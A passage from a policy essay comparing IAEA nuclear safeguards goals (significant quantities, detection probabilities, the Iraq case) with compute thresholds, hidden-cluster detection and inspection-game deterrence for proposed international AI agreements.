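The most persistent criticism is that a bomb needs much less material than a significant quantity. Cochran and Paine (1995) made this case in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20,000 tonnes of TNT. Cochran and Paine estimated that 3 kg in the same design would still produce a twentieth of that force, enough to devastate a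 city centre, and that a sophisticated designer could produce the same explosion with 1 kg. They wanted the IAEA to cut its figures roughly eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

American practice gave them some support. The government allowed its weapons experts to say publicly that 4 kg of plutonium was enough for a bomb, and its nuclear regulator applied the strictest security rules to anyone holding 2 kg.

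Other experts were divided, according to press reports that Cochran and Paine reprinted. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the government on nuclear weapons, favoured 4 kg or perhaps somewhat less. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, agreed that experts could build a bomb with less than 8 kg but doubted that terrorists could, and thought that announcing a lower standard would be a mistake. Marilyn Meigs, who worked for a company that extracted plutonium from used fuel, suspected that the real aim was to close down her industry.

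The IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, conceded to the Wall Street Journal that the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high, but said that its member states set them. Those states preferred the higher figures partly because of the cost. The agency was spending $68 million a year on inspections, and Kyd thought this could easily double if it had to account for smaller amounts. The sampling formula shows why he expected a large increase. In the store described above, a threshold of 1 kg would mean looking for a single falsified container, so inspectors would have to check 90 containers instead of 37.

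Bruno Pellaud, the head of the agency's safeguards department, gave a more formal answer in a letter to Cochran and Paine. The agency had reviewed the figures repeatedly, considering the mass needed, access to weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and had never found enough reason to change them. He added that safeguards have some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount, not just 8 kg or more. This is true, but the chance falls quickly as the amount shrinks. Inspectors who check 37 containers have a 91 per cent chance of catching a state that empties five, 61 per cent if it empties two and 37 per cent if it empties one. Two containers hold 3.2 kg, which on Cochran and Paine's estimate is enough for a small bomb of the Nagasaki type.

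Cochran and Paine seem to have been right on the technical point. The agency defines a significant quantity as an amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, and its spokesman accepted that less than 8 kg would be enough. The 8 kg figure is a compromise between physics and what the member states were prepared to pay, although the definition mentions only the physics. The agency has not changed the figure since.

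### Measurement error at large plants

Sampling works for containers, but in plants that handle nuclear material as liquid or powder, the agency relies on bookkeeping. It takes the stock at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the stock measured at the end. The difference is called material unaccounted for. It is rarely zero, even when nobody has diverted anything, because every measurement has some error and material gets stuck in pipes and machinery.

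The IAEA's glossary gives the expected error in this balance as 1 per cent (one standard deviation) at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Used fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so a small plant that processes 80 tonnes of fuel a year handles 800 kg of plutonium. Cochran calculates that the unexplained difference at such a plant would be about half to one significant quantity a year. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, so a 1 per cent error there is 80 kg of plutonium, or ten significant quantities.

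If such a plant balanced its material accounts once a year and the agency accepted a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the loss of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 1 per cent to only about 1.3 per cent. The state would have to take about 290 kg before the chance of detection reached 90 per cent.

A smaller significant quantity would make this problem worse. Cochran and Paine describe a hypothetical fuel factory where 15 kg of plutonium builds up in the equipment each year, and the operators can measure it only to within 10 per cent. After five years the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, close to the present significant quantity. If the significant quantity were 1 kg, inspectors would have to ask the factory to shut down and clean out its equipment within the first year.

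The agency acknowledges in its glossary that when a plant holds or processes very large amounts of nuclear material, the probability of detecting a diversion hidden in the measurement error is low. The agency also watches for trends over several years and supplements the accounts with cameras and seals. Cochran and Paine doubted that cameras and seals would reliably catch a diversion carefully planned by the people who run the plant.

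Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the goals. The experts who wrote them in 1977 meant them as guidelines. Marvin Miller, whose critique the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center paper revisits, thought it reasonable to treat them as performance criteria that effective safeguards should meet. On his view, if accounting can't detect the loss of 8 kg from a large plant, the agency needs another safeguard that can before it can claim to be safeguarding the plant effectively.

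Cochran also criticized the timeliness goals. He found the agency's estimate of 7 to 10 days for turning metal into bomb parts realistic, since he estimated that Los Alamos made the last parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But the corresponding goal is a month, so a state could finish the parts before an inspection was due. He added that limited resources and resistance from member countries made inspections less frequent than the goals implied.

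### What the accounts missed in Iraq

All of these criticisms concern material that a state has declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, but it was secretly trying to enrich uranium elsewhere. The scale of this effort became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991. One method used calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with large magnets. The United States had built them during the Second World War and later published the details. RMI's *Lessons from Iraq* (2017) criticises the assumption that Iraq would choose a more modern and efficient method, and faults national intelligence services and the IAEA for missing the programme.

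A larger sample would not have helped, because N in the sampling formula is the number of items the state has declared, and Iraq had not declared its secret material. Inspectors could have measured every declared item without learning anything about the calutrons.

In 1993 the agency began a reform programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing safeguards agreement. It obliges them to report on activities such as uranium mining and the export of nuclear equipment, and gives inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and analyse the particles they pick up. Cochran, who criticises most of the system, quotes Miller's judgement that such samples have dramatically improved the detection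 of illicit enrichment at declared plants since 1995.

The Additional Protocol forbids the agency to check this extra information "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors are supposed to use specific questions to choose where to go. That makes the chance of detection much harder to calculate. In its glossary, the agency suggests estimating it from how often inspectors look, how long the evidence lasts and how likely they are to recognise it. If traces last three months and inspectors visit once a year at a random time, they have a 25 per cent chance of arriving while the traces are there. But this assumes that they know which building to visit. Miller estimated that a secret centrifuge plant able to make enough uranium for a bomb each year could fit into about 500 square metres, and that air sampling over a wide area would probably not reveal it.

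There is no agreed figure for secret sites comparable to the 90 per cent for declared containers, though researchers have tried to fill this gap. Listner, Canty and colleagues worked on probabilities for secret sites in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. Three decades after the discoveries in Iraq, Arno (2022) addressed the targets themselves in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*.

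### The state-level approach

Iraq also changed how the agency distributes its effort. Between 1988 and 1995 the agency had developed the Safeguards Criteria, which set out what inspectors should do at each type of facility and how often. It assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a bomb, so it treated a store of plutonium in one country the same as a similar store in another.

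Under the state-level approach, analysts look at the country as a whole and work out the technically plausible ways it could obtain one significant quantity of bomb-ready metal. For example, it could divert used fuel, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. The analysts are not supposed to judge whether the government intends to do any of this. The agency then sets and prioritizes objectives for detecting steps along these paths, and chooses inspections to meet them. It also considers six factors specific to the country, including its nuclear industry, its own accounting system and how well it cooperates with inspectors.

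The agency still uses numbers. Analysts still look for the diversion of a significant quantity, and a target can still be a required probability of detecting that diversion within a set period. But the targets are no longer uniform, since the agency can now set different ones for similar facilities in different countries. "Detection time" also has a looser meaning. In 2001 it meant the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, but by 2022 it meant an estimate of the time available to detect a step along a path. The agency sets out its approach to each country in an internal document, so outsiders can't check whether it has met its targets.

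The change caused a serious dispute when the secretariat explained it in the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). Rockwood, a former lawyer at the agency, describes the response as "decidedly vitriolic". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), governments were partly confused, because the agency had used several names for its evolving system and they were unsure which countries it would cover. They also asked whether the agency could check all the information it would need, and whether its investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it meant to use elsewhere. Russia in particular questioned the agency's use of information from third parties, which can include other countries' intelligence services.

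At the member states' request, the IAEA issued a clarification, *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2014). The Russian ambassador, Berdennikov, welcomed its assurances that political considerations would not be among the state-specific factors and that the agency would not use the approach to obtain access that only the Additional Protocol provides. The current glossary reflects the same concerns by describing the list of six factors as exhaustive and stating that the agency assesses them objectively.

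Russia's worry was reasonable. Inspectors can weigh 8 kg of plutonium, but how well a country cooperates is partly a matter of opinion, and a government that receives more inspections than its neighbour will want to know who made that judgement. Still, going back to the uniform system would not have solved the original problem, because that system had concentrated on declared material and missed Iraq's secret programme. In *IAEA Safeguards*, Hibbs, Kuchinov and other American and Russian experts write that the new approach has also complicated how the secretariat reaches its conclusions and evaluates its own effectiveness.

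### What a numerical goal provides

With numerical goals, the IAEA could work out how many inspectors it needed and tell governments what more confidence would cost. An AI agreement could do the same only after settling on a compute equivalent of the significant quantity. Uniform goals also made it easier for countries to accept inspections, because nobody had to accuse them of anything first. FDD (2017), an American think tank, describes the safeguards criteria as "uniform and nondiscriminatory". Outsiders could also judge the agency against its goals. FDD notes that the agency's annual implementation report shows how far it has attained its verification goals, and Cochran and Paine could criticise the figure of 8 kg only because the agency had published it.

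Equal treatment means that a country with a large, open nuclear industry gets many more inspections than one with a few declared sites and a secret programme. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, praises the timeliness goals for their clarity but objects that they require calculations about hundreds of low-risk facilities, and that the agency lacks the resources to meet them everywhere.

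A figure such as 90 per cent also covers less than it may seem to. It is the chance that inspectors will find a falsified item in a declared store, if the state removes at least 8 kg and the instruments work. It doesn't measure the chance of catching a state that wants a bomb, or how strongly inspections discourage such a state, an effect the agency's glossary calls "essentially non-quantifiable".

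Meeting the goals also depends on inspectors having access. Iran has produced highly enriched uranium, for which the timeliness goal is one month. In September 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's nuclear programme for more than a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*. That month the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching its obligations, the first such report in 20 years, according to Murphy's Reuters article *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of military attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

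## How large an AI violation would have to be to matter

An AI agreement would need to specify an amount of compute that the verifier must not miss, as the IAEA does with 8 kg of plutonium. The IAEA's figure has its faults, but it started from what physicists knew about bombs, and nobody has comparable knowledge about AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, but they still had to choose a limit for *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

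Negotiators could use the old American test of military significance. To apply it to AI, they would have to name the harm they fear, identify the capability that would cause it, estimate how much compute yields that capability, and work out what size of training run or cluster supplies that much compute.

### From the harm to the compute

How large a violation must be to matter depends mostly on which harm the agreement is meant to prevent. In Daley's US-China agreement, each government wants to avoid being surprised by a much stronger system. A hidden training run therefore matters only if it can compete with the runs both countries carry out openly, although people disagree about whether a small lead could become decisive. Scher and colleagues fear artificial superintelligence, which their treaty defines as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". For them,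 a hidden run matters if it brings anyone closer to superintelligence, even if it is far behind the declared projects.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), MIRI's most recent restatement of the plan, counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause a catastrophe, if it can substantially help develop another model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model that is good at AI research therefore counts, even if it could not hurt anyone itself.

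The weakest step is translating a limit on capabilities into a limit on compute. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they reason from existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train and did not seem catastrophically dangerous, so they set their limit below that, at 10^24. This reasoning can show that an amount of compute was safe with the algorithms of 2025, but not how much compute would be dangerous.

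### A thousand chips for ninety days

The last step is arithmetic. Researchers usually measure computing capacity in H100s, after an Nvidia chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose a government hides 1,000 of them, a tenth of the cluster in the earlier example, and runs them at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days:

1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

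That is enough to train DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips would cost roughly $31 million, which almost any government could afford.

It is much smaller than the largest training runs. In mid-2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations, some 160 times as many. Newer models may have used more, but developers often keep the figure secret. Epoch AI has projected that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027.

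Legislators have set compute thresholds in the same range. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 of 2025 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26. Both laws impose duties on developers but do not prohibit the training.

The draft treaties would ban training runs above a set limit, but their limits differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give a figure. Scher and colleagues set the lowest limit, at 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who propose a "pause button" for AI, would ban runs above 10^25. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10^25 and ban runs only above 10^27, as would Aguirre.

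| Operations in one run | Who uses the figure | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues (ban) | 325 |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues (ban), Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre (licence), EU AI Act (duties) | 3,250 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 (duties) | 32,500 |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre (ban) | 325,000 |

The hidden run of 3 × 10^24 operations is three times the lowest of these limits and 0.3 per cent of the highest. It would be a serious breach of MIRI's treaty, but it would hardly matter under Daley's agreement if two countries were openly training models the size of Grok 4.

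Some proposals also limit the size of clusters, which inspectors can check before any model is trained. Scher and colleagues would require every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. They calculate that 16 H100s running at 50 per cent of full speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, even in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. Few private individuals own that many chips. Barnett keeps the same design but adds no new figures.

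Baker and colleagues roughly define a "large-scale" use of compute as one that takes thousands of high-end chips several months, and suggest that negotiators might set the threshold as high as hundreds of thousands of chips. They meant the definition to change as the frontier moves. They didn't set it lower partly because verification methods based on sampling and approximation may be unable to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

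If smaller training runs count as violations, inspectors have to find smaller data centres, which are harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot a data centre of about 10,000 H100s, which draws 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this evidence is thin, because it comes from a single study using public data. Intelligence agencies may do better, or they may do worse if a government is hiding the site. Still, a limit of 10^24 FLOP seems to require finding clusters in ordinary-looking buildings, while a run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days needs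 a cluster that would be very hard to hide.

### What better algorithms do to the limit

The compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year as researchers find more efficient ways to train models, whereas a bomb needs as much plutonium today as it did in 1977. As a check on its main estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this decline by comparing the first model that reached a certain level of capability with later models that matched it using less compute. Barnett cites published estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times less compute each year.

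The table shows how this would change the number of H100s needed to produce, in 90 days, a model as capable as the one from the hidden run of 1,000 chips. The middle case is 10 times a year.

| | 3 times less a year | 10 times less a year | 60 times less a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After one year | 333 | 100 | 17 |
| After two years | 111 | 10 | 1, for 25 days |
| After three years | 37 | 1 | 1, for 10 hours |

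Even at the slowest rate, by the third year a cluster of 16 chips, which MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored, could do the same work in about seven months. At the fastest rate, compute limits would be useless within two years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, or about two years of ordinary progress.

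A hidden project might gain less than these rates imply. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more at larger scale. If this is right, much of the measured progress happened because companies were spending more on compute each year, and an agreement that kept training runs small would also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens its limit. But the finding rests partly on extrapolation, so a verifier would be unwise to depend on it.

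To address this, MIRI proposes restricting the research as well. Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would need some restrictions of this kind. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with them, but research leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre does. Scher and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that few people could contribute to the research, by their estimate thousands or tens of thousands.

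Baker and colleagues doubt that an agreement could keep a fixed limit indefinitely. They suggest using verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before the same capabilities become cheap. The size of a significant violation would then change over time, in a direction that depends on the agreement's purpose. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so an agreement concerned with one country's lead over another could raise its threshold as the declared runs grew. An agreement meant to prevent a particular capability would have to lower its threshold as that capability became cheaper. The first kind is easier to verify, but it does nothing about a danger that many smaller countries and companies could eventually create.

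### Violations in pieces

A government could also try to stay below the limit by splitting up the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a group of clusters, each with about 5,000 chips, that jointly carry out one large run. Seven of them could reach 10^26 operations in 90 days if the slower connections between sites did not reduce their efficiency. In practice they would lose some, but Barnett notes that leading AI companies keep publishing better methods for this kind of distributed training, and Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that the losses will be small.

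Scher and colleagues define a cluster to include chips in different places if fast links connect them or they work on the same task, and they limit a cluster's total memory. Under these rules, 63 rooms with 16 chips each would be illegal if they trained a model together. But inspectors can't check the connections of rooms they don't know about. Barnett suggests tightening the memory limit, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the problem to intelligence agencies, and concedes that a competent adversary might get past the internet providers.

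A cheater can also combine different kinds of violation. Baker and colleagues describe one that uses some unaccounted-for chip time in declared data centres and some chips in a secret one. If the verifier tolerates anything below 10^25 operations in each category, the total could be almost 2 × 10^25. They propose halving each threshold, so that two violations too small to catch can't add up to one that matters. With more categories, each threshold has to be lower still.

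In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker wanted to catch "patterns of marginal violations" but didn't define a pattern. A pattern is easier to define for compute, at least in principle, because operations can be added up. An agreement could limit a country's total unexplained compute over a year, in addition to the limit on any single run. It would still need a rule for deciding whether several rounds of training on the same model count as one run.

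### What compute does not measure

All this assumes that the danger comes from one big run, but the largest run doesn't always produce the best model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 used more training data than any earlier model, but testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some suspected that xAI lacked the other companies' algorithmic improvements.

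Those improvements come from experiments, and the big companies use a great deal of compute to run them. A secret cluster could run them too. In 90 days, the 1,000 chips in the example could run 300 experiments of 10^22 operations each, and none would exceed even the lowest limit on a training run. If one of them revealed a way to train models with a third of the compute, it would be worth as much as tripling the number of chips in every later run. To prohibit these experiments, an agreement would have to limit the cluster itself or ban the research, and MIRI's treaty does both.

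The other gap is the use of finished models. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If the model can do AI research, a handful of chips could produce better algorithms without any training. A government could also steal a model instead of training one. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, so a thief could carry a model of that size on a portable drive. Once a model that can do AI research exists, the significant quantity of compute could shrink to a few chips, and Barnett knows of no way for a country to prove that it has deleted every copy.

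This is why MIRI wants to stop dangerous models at the training stage but would let people keep using existing ones. When Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty, they thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. A year later, Barnett described AI companies as racing to automate AI research. If the companies succeed before an agreement takes effect, its negotiators will have to decide which uses of a model are significant, and counting operations won't help them much.

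### When an unseen fifth matters

These calculations help assess the case that Harack and colleagues left open, in which a perfect verification system covers 80 per cent of a country's computing hardware. In a country with a million H100s, the 200,000 unmonitored chips could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, slightly more than it took to train Grok 4. In a country with 10,000 H100s, the 2,000 unmonitored chips could perform about 6 × 10^24, which is about 1 per cent of what Grok 4 took but six times MIRI's limit. As Scher and colleagues argue, the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

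Negotiators could therefore decide what size of run they want to rule out and calculate the coverage they need. For the country with a million chips, keeping a hidden 90-day run below 10^27 operations would require about 68 per cent coverage. Keeping it below 10^26 would require almost 97 per cent, below 10^25 about 99.7 per cent, and below 10^24 about 99.97 per cent. If the hidden project could last a year instead of 90 days, only about a quarter as many chips could be left uncovered for the same limit.

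It also matters which chips are missing. A government would struggle to use gaming cards in people's homes for a large run, but if the unseen fifth is in military data centres that inspectors may not enter, it would have the chips it needs for a secret project.

A hidden fifth of a country's chips could matter even to a government that cares only about its lead. The declared chips would outnumber the hidden ones four to one, but most declared chips are busy serving customers or belong to companies that don't build frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had only about 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In a country with much of the world's compute, a single project using a fifth of the chips could have as much compute as a leading company.

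Outsiders can currently cover roughly 80 per cent of chips, but in a much weaker sense, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is or what it is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million. One government is very unlikely to have all of the remaining chips, but if it did, and if they were as fast as H100s, it could perform 3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days.

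### Setting the limit below the danger

One response to so much uncertainty is to set the legal limit far below any level considered dangerous. Scher and colleagues say their limit of 10^24 provides "breathing room" and a buffer against better algorithms.

A margin between the legal limit and the point where danger begins makes the verifier's job easier. Suppose danger begins at 10^26 operations and the legal limit is 10^24. The hidden run of 1,000 chips would be illegal, but more than 30 times too small to be dangerous. The verifier could then tolerate a fair chance of missing it and concentrate on finding clusters of 30,000 chips, which are much easier to spot. The margin disappears if governments require the verifier to catch every run above 10^24, because that lowers the significant quantity to the legal limit.

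Algorithmic progress also uses up the margin. A hundredfold margin would last about four years if the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, two years at a factor of 10, and just over a year at a factor of 60. After that the parties would have to lower the limit. Under MIRI's treaty, the head of its technical body could do so immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. A lasting change would need the approval of both the United States and China. The IAEA has never managed to lower its 8 kg threshold, and an AI agency might need to get its limit lowered every few years.

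MIRI's treaty would burden permitted work. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another that large without a special exemption. Any run above 10^22 operations, about a week's work for 16 chips, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer would have to report all its code and training data in advance. Scher and colleagues allow exemptions for things like medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. These would reduce the burden, but every exemption above the limit creates a large legal run that inspectors have to distinguish from a forbidden one.

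A lower limit also means more places to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 drawing more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. MIRI's threshold of 16 chips is lower still. A government that fears extinction may accept that much inspection, but one that signed Daley's agreement in order to avoid surprises would gain very little from it, because a hidden training run of 10^24 operations is a five-hundredth the size of Grok 4's.

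## When a modest chance of detection deters cheating

Once negotiators have agreed how large a violation must be to matter, they have to decide how likely the verifier must be to catch one. If a single missed violation would ruin the agreement, they need near certainty. If they mainly want to discourage governments from cheating, a much lower chance may be enough, because a government also has to consider what happens if the others find out.

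### The basic condition

Suppose a government gets nothing extra from complying, gains G if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses L if the verifier catches it. With a detection probability of p, cheating brings it on average

(1 − p)G − pL

Cheating does not pay if this is below zero, which means

p > G / (G + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives this condition for arms control treaties in general. If the loss from discovery is four times the gain from undetected cheating, L = 4G and the threshold is 20 per cent. A verifier that would detect just over one violation in five could then deter them all. The threshold rises to 50 per cent if the gain equals the loss, and to 80 per cent if the gain is four times the loss.

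By the same formula, a detection probability of p deters any government whose gain from cheating is less than p/(1 − p) times its loss if caught. The IAEA's three planning levels are 90, 50 and 20 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of detection deters a government whose gain is less than nine times its loss. At 50 per cent the gain has to be smaller than the loss, and at 20 per cent it has to be smaller than a quarter of the loss.

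Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same reasoning to an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI development. Each country gets 2.5 units if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it secretly resumes work and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if the other finds out and both start racing. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses it 1.5 if it is detected, so a cheat is worse off on average when the chance of detection is above 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. The example includes no sanctions, so the only punishment for cheating is losing the benefits of the pause.

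These numbers are illustrative, and Gan admits that no evidence guides the values behind them. But they show that monitoring can deter cheating without giving much assurance of catching it. At the 32 per cent threshold, a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring. On Gan's assumptions about cost, neither country would agree to that much, since the most they would accept gives a detection probability of about 49 per cent.

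### The assumptions behind it

The condition depends on many assumptions. One decision-maker chooses once, between complying and a violation of a fixed size. That person knows the detection probability p, the gain G and the loss L, and cares only about the average result, so a certain loss of 10 is as bad as a one in ten chance of losing 100. Either nobody notices the violation and the cheat keeps the whole gain, or the verifier notices in time and the penalty always follows, leaving the cheat worse off by L. The verifier never accuses a government that has complied, and the detection probability stays the same however hard the cheat tries to hide.

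Setting the value of compliance at zero also assumes that a government is safe if it complies. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that weak verification gives each state a reason to cheat before the other does. Suppose a suspicious government values compliance at −G because its rival may already be pulling ahead. If nothing else changes, the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating doubles from 20 to 40 per cent.

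Verification can also make cheating less valuable. A report for the US government, *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), treats this effect as separate from the chance of detection. A government that has to hide its work may work slowly, in small buildings and without proper tests. Paul Nitze similarly predicted that secret Soviet missiles would become less and less reliable. If hiding halves the gain from cheating and the loss from being caught stays the same, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from, say, 20 per cent to 11 per cent.

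According to Avenhaus, arms control officials often complain that game theorists assume a state might break a treaty it has just ratified. He answers that nobody can show compliance is a government's best choice without working out what the government would get from cheating.

### What repetition adds

Many violations take years, which gives the verifier more than one opportunity to detect them. If it has a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret weapons plant in any one year, and each year's chance is independent of the others, its chance of finding the plant within ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. With L = 4G, the cumulative chance passes the 20 per cent threshold in the third year.

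*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes an example from auditing. An auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 data protection controls each year and recognises 80 per cent of the faults in the controls it checks. The auditor therefore has a 32 per cent chance of finding a particular fault in one audit (8/20 × 0.8) and a 69 per cent chance of finding it over three audits.

Repeated chances of detection strengthen deterrence most when the cheat gains nothing until the end, as with a weapons programme that is useless until it produces a bomb. They help much less if each year of cheating brings its own gain. In the game in von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016), a cheat keeps the gains from earlier violations even if the inspector catches a later one. The cheat then decides afresh each year whether to risk a violation, so the chance of detection within that year has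 to exceed the threshold.

A modest chance of detection also helps less when the violation is quick. A verifier with a 10 per cent chance per year of detecting a violation has only about a 2.6 per cent chance of noticing a 90-day training run while it is under way. To reach 20 per cent within 90 days, it would need a yearly chance of about 60 per cent.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the chance of detection each year is independent of the other years. Suppose that half of the possible hiding places are invisible to the verifier, and that it has a 20 per cent chance each year of finding a plant in the other half. The average chance is still 10 per cent a year, but the chance of detection over ten years is 45 per cent instead of 65, and it cannot exceed 50 per cent however long the verifier searches. A cheat who knows which places are invisible can hide a plant there without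 risk of detection. In the extreme case, where the verifier's method either works in the first year or never works, ten years of searching are no more likely to find the plant than one.

The same thing happens to the auditor if it overlooks faults because it doesn't understand them. It will overlook them again next year, so its chance of detecting a fault over three audits falls from 69 to 63 per cent, and can never exceed 80 per cent. In general, if cheating is easier to detect in some hiding places than in others, the cumulative probability of detection is lower than it would be if the inspections were independent. For example, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq regularly but missed its secret enrichment programme because every visit had the same blind spot. A verifier gains more from adding a method that fails for different reasons than from repeating the old one.

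### The least watched route

A cheat can also choose where to cheat. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large-scale AI into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the declared work produced the declared models and outputs, that these have the properties the rules require, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a large hidden data centre or a scattered collection of chips. A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks, and will choose the weakest if it wants to minimise its chance of discovery. The whole system is therefore only as likely to detect such a cheat as its weakest check is. If the verifier would catch 95 per cent of violations in declared data centres but only 15 per cent of those in hidden ones, the system's detection probability is 15 per cent, and better sensors in the declared data centres would not change it.

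Using several methods to detect the same kind of violation raises the chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If these three each had an independent 30 per cent chance of revealing a hidden data centre, at least one would do so 66 per cent of the time. The chances would not be independent if a government staffed the project with a few very loyal people, because that would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

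Baker and colleagues offer the weak-link rule as a heuristic, and note that it ignores small violations on several routes that add up. It also ignores differences in how much a violator would gain from each route. Suppose that a violation in a declared data centre would gain G, while a hidden data centre would be so expensive and slow that it gained only a fifth as much. With a penalty of 4G, the threshold for the hidden data centre is about 5 per cent, so a 15 per cent chance of detection would be more than enough to deter cheating there. A route is a concern when its detection probability is below its own threshold. Avenhaus reports a similar result from the mathematics of arms control, where the inspector has to put the most effort where cheating is most profitable.

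### A cheat who counts the inspections

So far p has been fixed, but a verifier with limited resources has to decide when to inspect, and a cheat will try to guess when that will be. An inspection game is a mathematical model of this contest. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, trace the field to 1961. Early studies were about a nuclear test ban. After 1968 attention moved to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its material accounts, and from 1985 it turned to the INF Treaty, the chemical weapons ban and the failures in Iraq and North Korea.

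Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published one of the first such games in 1962. Von Stengel explains and extends it. The verifier has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The prover can violate the agreement once and can count the inspections as they happen. An inspection in the same period as the violation always detects it.

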